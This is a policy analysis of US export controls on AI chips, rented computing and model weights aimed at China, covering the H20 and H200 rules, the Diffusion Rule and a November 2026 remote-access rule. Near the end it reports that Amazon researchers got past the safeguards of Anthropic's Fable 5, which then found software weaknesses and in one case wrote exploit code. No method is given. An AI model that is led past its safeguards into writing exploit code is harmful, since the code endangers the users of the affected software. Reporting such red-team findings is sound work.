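Every claim about what the controls did to Chinese AI compares what happened with what would have happened if China could have bought American chips freely after 2022. Nobody can observe that alternative, and people make different assumptions about it.

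China accounted for 26% of NVIDIA's revenue in the year before the first controls. For a rough estimate of the controls' effect, suppose that without them China would hold 20% of the world's compute today instead of 10%, with the difference coming out of the American share. The United States would then have about 3 times China's compute (62% to 20%) instead of about 7 times (72% to 10%). By the lag formula, at fivefold growth, China would be about 8 months behind instead of about 15, so the controls would have added about six months to its lag.

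Estimates of the actual gap between models differ by more than that, so an effect of this size would be hard to detect. The 20% is also a guess. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, and might not have been able to afford twice as many chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-run contest between open and closed models as "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". Someone who sees AI as ordinary business could attribute much of China's compute shortage to low revenue rather than to the controls.

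Jin and colleagues try to get around the problem with a comparison group. They measured how often, around major American policy events, developers copied language-model software projects to build on them. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. They treat the American figure as the increase that would have happened among Chinese developers anyway, which leaves a difference of 0.131. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted compute.

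The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together, which is doubtful. Beijing had been promoting open-source software since at least 2015, and Chinese labs were releasing popular models in the same years. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Their result is also about software, although they cite earlier research suggesting that the restrictions spurred China to replace foreign technology with its own.

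Models of future chip supply, such as Rhodium Group's, assume a weak or a strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking and calculate the American advantage in each case. In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, strict controls give the US a 17-fold advantage if the expansion is weak and a 5-fold advantage if it is strong. With renting through US cloud companies, the advantage is 5-fold if the expansion is weak and 3-fold if it is strong.

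If the controls have no effect on the expansion, strict ones are better for the United States whether the expansion is weak or strong. But if strict controls turn a weak expansion into a strong one, the United States gets 5 times with or without them, and gives up the sales for nothing. The answer therefore depends on whether strict controls strengthen the expansion, which is disputed and which the model takes as an input.

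The historical evidence is mixed on whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. Beijing started its national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It added 204 billion in 2019, soon after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, and 344 billion in 2024. The rounds grew each time, and by more after the 2022 controls, but three rounds are too few to tell whether Beijing was reacting to the controls or continuing a trend.

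Washington has also loosened its rules, which should help test whether the controls are driving China's push for self-sufficiency. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calculates that a recent revision cuts the gap between the best restricted chip and the best available one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing let hardly any of them in, which supports Bresnick's view that it would pursue self-sufficiency with or without the controls. Huang could answer that the controls had already started that pursuit and that licensing chip sales can't stop it.

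Controls on chips send Chinese buyers to Huawei, which should speed up Chinese chipmaking, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how much Huawei's suppliers can make. IFP argues that the limit on production is the stronger effect, and that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips in any case. The output figures fit that argument for now. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, expects controls to delay China without securing a lasting American lead.

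Memory is where the controls have most plausibly sped up China's chip industry. Until December 2024, Huawei could buy high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and had little reason to wait for a Chinese supplier. Now CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expected to expand its production of this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI projects that this will shrink NVIDIA's advantage in usable memory from 73 times to 11. Over the same two years, NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from about 3 times to 9, so faster progress in memory would still leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as NVIDIA.

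## Rules on selling chips to China

The best limit on chip sales to China depends on the aim. If the aim is lead time, Washington should count China's total compute and stop sales at a fixed amount. If the aim is market position, the limit should rise with the best American chip so that NVIDIA always has something worth buying, or Washington should charge for sales instead of limiting them. If the concern is military use, Washington should check who the buyer is. Since 2022, it has tried all of these except the fixed total.

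### Slow chips add up

A limit on the speed of each chip doesn't limit compute, because a buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. That costs extra electricity, and the chips lose time waiting for data from each other. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card weak enough to comply with the export rules. The main licensing threshold is a TPP of 4,800, so the order is worth at most:

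3,000,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 910,000 H200s

The true figure is probably lower, and such cards are poor at training large models. But they can run finished models, which frees better chips for training, and the threshold wouldn't stop the three companies from ordering twice as many.

If the limit were a share of American sales, China's lag would stay constant however fast both countries' stocks grew. By the lag formula, if China could always buy half as much compute as American customers and training compute grew fivefold a year, China would stay about five months behind. Under a fixed total, the lag would grow every year, but NVIDIA would run out of permitted sales to China.

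### Thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600. NVIDIA soon offered China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400, and later did the same with the H100.

BIS justified the rule on military grounds, saying it was meant to keep sensitive technology from China's armed forces, intelligence services and security services. When BIS dropped the criterion for the speed of links between chips in October 2023, the American chip industry's trade association objected on economic grounds. It said broad controls imposed by one country alone would send foreign customers elsewhere without making America safer.

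The 2023 rule also created a lower band, starting at a TPP of 2,400, in which exporters of data-centre chips at least had to notify BIS before shipping to China. NVIDIA then built the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

NVIDIA cut the H20's calculating speed but kept its memory fast, since the rule set no limit on memory. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to write each new word. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read 70 gigabytes of weights 57 times a second, compared with 48 times for the H100. The H20 could therefore generate text for a single user faster than the H100, which has more than six times its TPP. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because calculating speed then matters more.

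### The H20 and the 15% share

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with equally fast memory or interconnects. According to NVIDIA's filing to investors, the official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is the military argument for export controls. John Moolenar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and the committee's senior Democrat had asked for limits on the H20 in January, after DeepSeek's success.

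The government changed its mind in July, during trade negotiations between the two countries. Lutnick, who wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, described the H20 as NVIDIA's fourth-best chip. A limit based on that ranking would rise whenever NVIDIA released a better chip, because a chip faster than the H20 would then become fourth-best. Moolenar objected that the H20 was "a powerful chip" that had helped companies like DeepSeek rise, as Wccftech reported. His argument was about keeping America's lead.

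In August NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said he might also allow a version of Blackwell slowed by 30% to 50%. Moolenar warned that taking a share would give the government an incentive to grant licences. Supporters of the transformative AI case would add that the charge does not make a chip any worse at training models.

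Chinese customers bought only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, so the government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. NVIDIA had told investors in August that the government had not yet published a regulation putting the arrangement into effect.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff quotes him giving American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons. He excluded Blackwell and its successor Rubin, saying American customers were already moving to them.

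The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule in January. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The rule's stated reason is instead the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Kessler's explanation is consistent with a limit that changes over time, although the rule doesn't raise the limit automatically.

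To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so NVIDIA can't qualify by designing a new chip just under the limits. The table compares the main chips, using the makers' published speeds.

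| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | US licences since summer 2025, but Beijing discouraged purchases |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case US review since January 2026, and limited by Beijing |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | On sale, but needs foreign memory |
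| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | On sale in small numbers |

The H200 is about a third faster than Huawei's fastest chip and has much faster memory. NVIDIA could have matched Huawei with a slower chip, but it needs a clearly better one if the aim is for Chinese developers to prefer NVIDIA. Selling China a clearly better chip worries people who care about lead time.

The cap on Chinese sales at half of American sales is looser than it sounds, because BIS counts total TPP from when American customers first received the chip. Chinese sales of the H200 can therefore eventually reach half of all American H200 sales, including those from past years, however few Americans still buy it. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own allowance. Blackwell sales to Americans don't increase the H200's allowance, which stops growing once Americans stop buying the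 H200.

Other conditions reflect the military case for export controls. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and must list any Chinese customers who will rent them remotely. A cloud company that buys the chips needs BIS's approval to share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application. BIS plans to check the seller's statements routinely, but it would struggle to check what happens to model weights inside a Chinese data centre.

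Members of both parties in Congress opposed the rule. At a hearing the day after BIS announced it, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that AI improves other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). This is the argument from recursive self-improvement, though Mast presented it as a matter of military competition. He also said that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy NVIDIA's chips freely (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). A week later his committee approved a bill that would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years. Amodei, making the transformative AI case, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

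### Can the government charge for a licence?

The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee to process a licence application. Taking 15% of a company's export revenue in return for a licence appears to break both rules. The share was based on the value of the exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than on the harbour services the exporter used.

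The better defence of the 15% share is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and NVIDIA could ship them straight to China, so they would not be exported "from any State". A weaker defence is that the companies agreed to the share, making it a term in a deal and not a tax, but they couldn't sell without agreeing. NVIDIA and AMD were the obvious companies to challenge the charge in court, but both wanted the licences.

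The 25% charge on the H200 avoids much of the legal problem because it is a tariff on imports. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for shipments from elsewhere. A laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. An H200 bound for China therefore has to enter the country, where the government can tax it. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff applies to certain chips that are not intended for use in the United States. An import tariff is unlikely to face the same legal scrutiny as a deal to take a 25% cut of the companies' sales to China, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*.

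The remaining objection is that the tariff doesn't serve its stated purpose. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House says in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) that the tariff is meant to encourage domestic production and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. But an H200 that enters America only for testing before going to China doesn't make the country more dependent on Taiwan. The chips American data centres buy do increase that dependence, and the tariff exempts them. The government can still cite a 1976 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to charge licence fees on imported oil under the same section. A court might give the president similar freedom here and accept the tariff.

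As economic policy, the charge puts American buyers first without anyone having to check a certificate, which the quota doesn't do. Suppose again that NVIDIA can sell a scarce chip for $30,000 in China or $28,000 in America. If the 25% applies to the full price, NVIDIA keeps $22,500 from the Chinese sale, so it earns more by selling to the American buyer. A Chinese buyer would have to offer more than $37,333 (28,000 ÷ 0.75) to get the chip.

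The charge does much less to extend lead time. If Chinese companies bought all their chips this way and paid the whole charge out of a fixed budget, they would get a quarter less compute. By the lag formula, that would add about two months.

### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Mast published the licence records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the approved total at 879,868. The committee also said that NVIDIA had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the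 matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The approved buyers included four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026):

- Tencent: 150,000 chips
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD: 4,000

Together that is 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that more than 30% of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. His percentage is right for approvals, but the records don't show deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The Pentagon also added some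 buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr. NVIDIA replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

If all the approved chips had arrived, China would have gained at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so the approved chips would have raised its compute by nearly half and cut its lag by about three months. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million and China had received them, the lag would have shrunk by about eight months.

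Very few H200s reached China. Reuters found in May that no deliveries had taken place. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Beijing was by then issuing import licences case by case, much as Washington issued export licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

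That leaves few places for them, since the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Both governments' rules allow them in Hong Kong, because American export rules treat it as part of China and Beijing's import limits apply to the mainland. This may be why about 600,000 H200s were sitting there, as two unnamed people told Reuters in November.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion. But the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the estimate is too high. At $30,000 a chip, the recorded sales amount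 to at most about 110,000 chips, an eighth of the approvals, which would shorten China's lag by less than two weeks.

Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. That is roughly $115,000 a chip, so buyers could easily have paid the 25% charge. Beijing's import limits did more to hold down sales than the American charge or quota.

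On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running NVIDIA after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to ship more, but gave no reason. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that national security was changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). NVIDIA also set up a board committee that day to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

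## Rules on chips in other countries and on rented computing

A Chinese company whose government blocks it from importing H200s can still rent them in Malaysia, so Washington also has to decide how many advanced chips to let into countries other than the United States and China. NVIDIA and the trade hawks disagree about selling to China, but they have little reason to disagree about selling to a country like Brazil, which neither sees as a rival. People who expect transformative AI are more likely to object to those sales.

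Supporters of export controls care where computing power is located. Smugglers can divert chips from a foreign data centre, and Chinese labs can rent computing time there. If an American company runs its best model there, spies can try to copy the model's weights. The host government also gains leverage over the data centre's owner, because it controls the land and the electricity supply.

In economic terms, a chip sold in Jakarta earns as much as one sold in Texas, and a buyer refused by the US government may turn to Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that overseas markets make up more than 80% of American chip sales and that companies need them to pay for research (SIA, 2024). But that share covers all chips. Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States suggests that AI chip sales depend much less on foreign buyers.

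### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to settle the question for the whole world five days before it left office, with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, faced almost no limits.
- China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial.
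- Everyone else, well over 100 countries, could buy chips up to a cap. This middle group included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states.

BIS set the middle group's caps in TPP. The table converts them into numbers of chips, using a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and about 36,000 for the Blackwell B200.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H200s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
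| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Ordinary sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| One approved local company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's limit of 50,000 chips. American cloud companies that got a general approval to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A company with a million H200s could have placed 70,000 in India and 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, but no more than 250,000 across the middle group.

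Approved companies also had to protect their data centres to the standard the US government sets for clouds holding its most sensitive unclassified data, guard the buildings, vet staff, account for the chips and report to BIS. Another part of the rule controlled model weights.

*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those willing to accept safeguards. Jake Sullivan, then in his last week as national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in America or with close allies, and would stop it from moving offshore as chip and battery production had. Sullivan's first reason belongs to the transformative AI case, while his second resembles Robert Lighthizer's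 argument from economic rivalry.

### Objections and withdrawal

NVIDIA called the rule "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, predicted that it would give most of the world market to Chinese companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the caps, arguing that the caps would make countries in the middle group doubt their supply and look elsewhere. This request suited Microsoft, which already ran secure data centres and could have met the standards more easily than most of its competitors.

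Allies disliked the ranking of countries as much as the numerical limits. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle group, which split its single market in two, and two European commissioners protested the day the rule came out.

The industry's main argument, that refused buyers would go to Huawei, depends on Huawei having chips to spare. To match one country's allocation of 790 million TPP with its newest chip, at a TPP of about 8,000, Huawei would have to supply:

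790,000,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 99,000 chips

Fifteen such countries would use up the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Chinese customers already want more than Huawei can produce. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement. The fear that buyers would turn to Huawei therefore had a weak basis for the three years the caps covered. It will have a stronger one later if Chinese factories catch up while buyers still remember how Washington treated them.

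Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tighter. In April 2025 it asked the government to reduce the maximum order size allowed without a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many small buyers. It also wanted middle-group countries with secure data centres to be able to buy more. Both requests seem to reflect a worry about theft and diversion rather than hostility towards middle-group countries such as Poland.

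BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". President Trump was in Riyadh that day, starting a tour of the Gulf.

The withdrawal created an ambiguity that officials apparently hadn't intended. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the part of the regulations containing the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, so exporters could wonder whether that requirement had lapsed too. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS didn't resolve this until its guidance of 31 May 2026, more than a year later.

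### Selling the whole package

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. The government can support selected packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and diplomatic help. The packages must still comply with export controls.

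This applies Lutnick's reasoning about addiction to friendlier customers, where it should work better. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from becoming dependent on NVIDIA because it had its own chip industry to protect. Brazil and Thailand have no maker of advanced AI chips, so they have less reason to interfere.

The Gulf agreements are the biggest test of the approach. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would largely use. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to supply up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, a fifth of them to G42. Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company, Humain, which agreed to buy NVIDIA chips for several hundred megawatts of data centres. Based on a rough conversion from SemiAnalysis's figure for smuggled chips, 5 gigawatts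 would power about 3 to 7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.9 million in all of China at the end of 2025.

The security terms depended on who would operate the chips and on government promises. American companies would run most of the Abu Dhabi data centres. The Emirates promised to align their technology rules with America's, to prevent diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Even at the B200's speed, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, 1.6 times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a whole middle-group country in ordinary sales over three years. G42 could, however, have applied for the higher limit for approved companies.

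David Sacks dismissed the fear of smuggling, arguing that server racks weigh about two tons, so an inspector can visit the building and count them. That is true of racks in a known building, but counting them doesn't reveal who is logging in or whether someone has copied a model's weights. The published terms covered those two risks in much less detail than the Diffusion Rule had.

### Why renting escaped the controls

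Chinese companies began renting AI chips early. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented NVIDIA A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* now calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

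Renting computing through the cloud was also legal. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a server and gets results back has received none of the controlled items.

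There is a decent argument for leaving the rules on rented chips as they are. A rented chip stays outside China, its owner can see who pays for it, and the US government can have it switched off, which it can't do with an H200 in Shenzhen. American or allied companies also collect the rent every year. But a lab that trains a model on rented chips can download the finished weights and keep them even if it later loses access to the chips. Renting out chips for inference is therefore much easier to reverse than renting them out for training.

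The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that bills to restrict remote access would probably hold back American AI development too. Cloud companies would lose customers and have to check the rest. Those costs are real, but someone worried about dangerous AI would want the customer checks even if China were not involved.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule gets around the 2009 opinion by attaching its conditions to the chip instead of the rental. Anyone who ships an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. BIS reviews the applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator also needs a licence, even though no chip moves, because US rules already treat a change in how someone uses an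 item abroad as a transfer.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s. In the faster Blackwell chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 Blackwell B200s

These would fill a little over four and a half of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. On 758 H200s, which have the same TPP as the chips DeepSeek used, the final training run for V3 would take about five months instead of two. A Chinese lab can therefore still train a model of that size abroad without anyone needing a licence under the new test, but it can't do the much larger runs that leading developers now do.

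The cap is a fixed amount of computing power, so it doesn't rise as chips get faster. But it applies to each data centre, or each group of data centres linked to work as one, and there is no limit on the total that a Chinese company or China as a whole can rent. A company could get 7,580 H200s by renting up to the cap at ten unconnected sites. These would be a poor substitute for one large cluster for training, but adequate for small experiments and for running finished models. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

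Data centres that already exceed the cap have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make operators comply if they need a steady supply of new NVIDIA chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute their obligations for those deployments.

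The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

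The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The policy of selling chips had been based in the Commerce Department under Lutnick, so the change suggests that the security side of the administration had gained ground.

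Companies reacted before and after the rule. In early November, Chinese AI firms were trying to rent more NVIDIA capacity abroad because they expected tighter limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By December, Nanos and colleagues were citing a Korean report that NVIDIA had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. If the reports are right, companies are for now stopping more business than the rule forbids. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

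The largest gap in the rules is inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license. In Rhodium's 2030 scenarios where Chinese chip production stays weak, letting Chinese firms rent computing through American cloud companies shortens their lag by about nine months. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals.

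### How much of the Diffusion Rule came back

When a draft of the new rule surfaced in August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The description fits the part about China. The Diffusion Rule tried to stop diversion by requiring licences for sales to most of the world. The new rule requires them for the five countries where officials think the risk is greatest, in addition to older requirements for the Gulf and some other places. It goes further than the Diffusion Rule on renting, because it sets an explicit limit on what Chinese customers can rent in any foreign data centre.

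The new rule does not restore the Diffusion Rule's limits on location, so it does not stop an American company from putting half of its computing power in one Gulf state if it can get the licences. India, Poland and Switzerland, whose purchases the Diffusion Rule capped, can buy freely again. Operators must check who their customers are and who owns them, but they no longer have to meet a general security standard for buildings, staff and stored model weights.

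The new rule addresses the military case for controls well, but the case from transformative AI only partly. It makes it harder for a Chinese lab to train on American chips abroad, but does little about the risk that a spy will steal an American model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, or that the host will use the campus as leverage. Those who favour chip sales for economic reasons kept most of what they wanted outside Southeast Asia and Brazil.

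Trump may not regard the matter as settled. On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, he said his administration was keeping data centres out of other countries to stop China from taking them over, and he promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that build them. Taken literally, this would go further than the Diffusion Rule and end both the Gulf projects and his own export programme. According to EconoTimes, he gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials. His remarks are therefore weak evidence of a new policy, but a foreign government choosing a supplier for the next ten years will still have noticed them.

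## Restrictions on AI models

The rules on chips and rented computing are meant to keep rivals from building strong models. Washington has also tried twice to control finished models. In January 2025 BIS wrote a rule that it never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models offline for 18 days, for Americans as well as foreigners.

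### What there is to control

Quotas can work for chips but make no sense for model weights. A rival needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, so it gains little if a few slip through. Weights are a file that can be copied with almost no effort, and a lab with one copy has the whole model, though it still needs chips to run it.

Most foreign users of an AI model never receive a copy of it. They send questions over the internet to the developer's servers and get answers back. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, this gives them access to a capability without moving the technology across the border. The developer can end that access within hours.

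| How a model reaches foreigners | What they get | Can anyone withdraw it later? | US control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs it and sells access | Answers | Yes | Letter of June 2026, lifted after 18 days |
| Someone sends or steals private weights | The model | Rarely | Rule of January 2025, never enforced |
| The developer publishes the weights | The model | No | Exempt from the 2025 rule |

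### The 2025 control on weights

The Diffusion Rule created an entry on the control list, 4E091, for the private weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H200 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that in training, the threshold works out at:

10^26 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or 70 million chip-hours

Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H200s running for three months. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would have used about a fifth of that computation even if its chips had run at full 8-bit speed throughout.

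The licence requirement applied worldwide, according to JD Supra. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, as long as they didn't send weights to an arms-embargoed country. The rule also covered some weights made abroad on chips containing American technology, so a Chinese lab that trained a large private model on NVIDIA chips could in theory have needed an American licence to export it.

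BIS exempted open-weight models because nobody can control who gets a file once it is public. It also exempted private models weaker than the best open one, so each strong open release would have reduced the number of controlled models. A foreign lab could have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights, which would have spread the model much further.

The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights would have mattered most when an American company wanted to run its best model in a data centre abroad. It would have done little to stop spies, because they would steal the weights without applying for a licence. The rule's security conditions for data centres would have been more useful to people worried about theft, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner. BIS enforced neither the licence requirement nor the security conditions before it dropped the rule in May 2025.

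### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, who use it to find and fix software flaws. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

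Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to find software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a weakness. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

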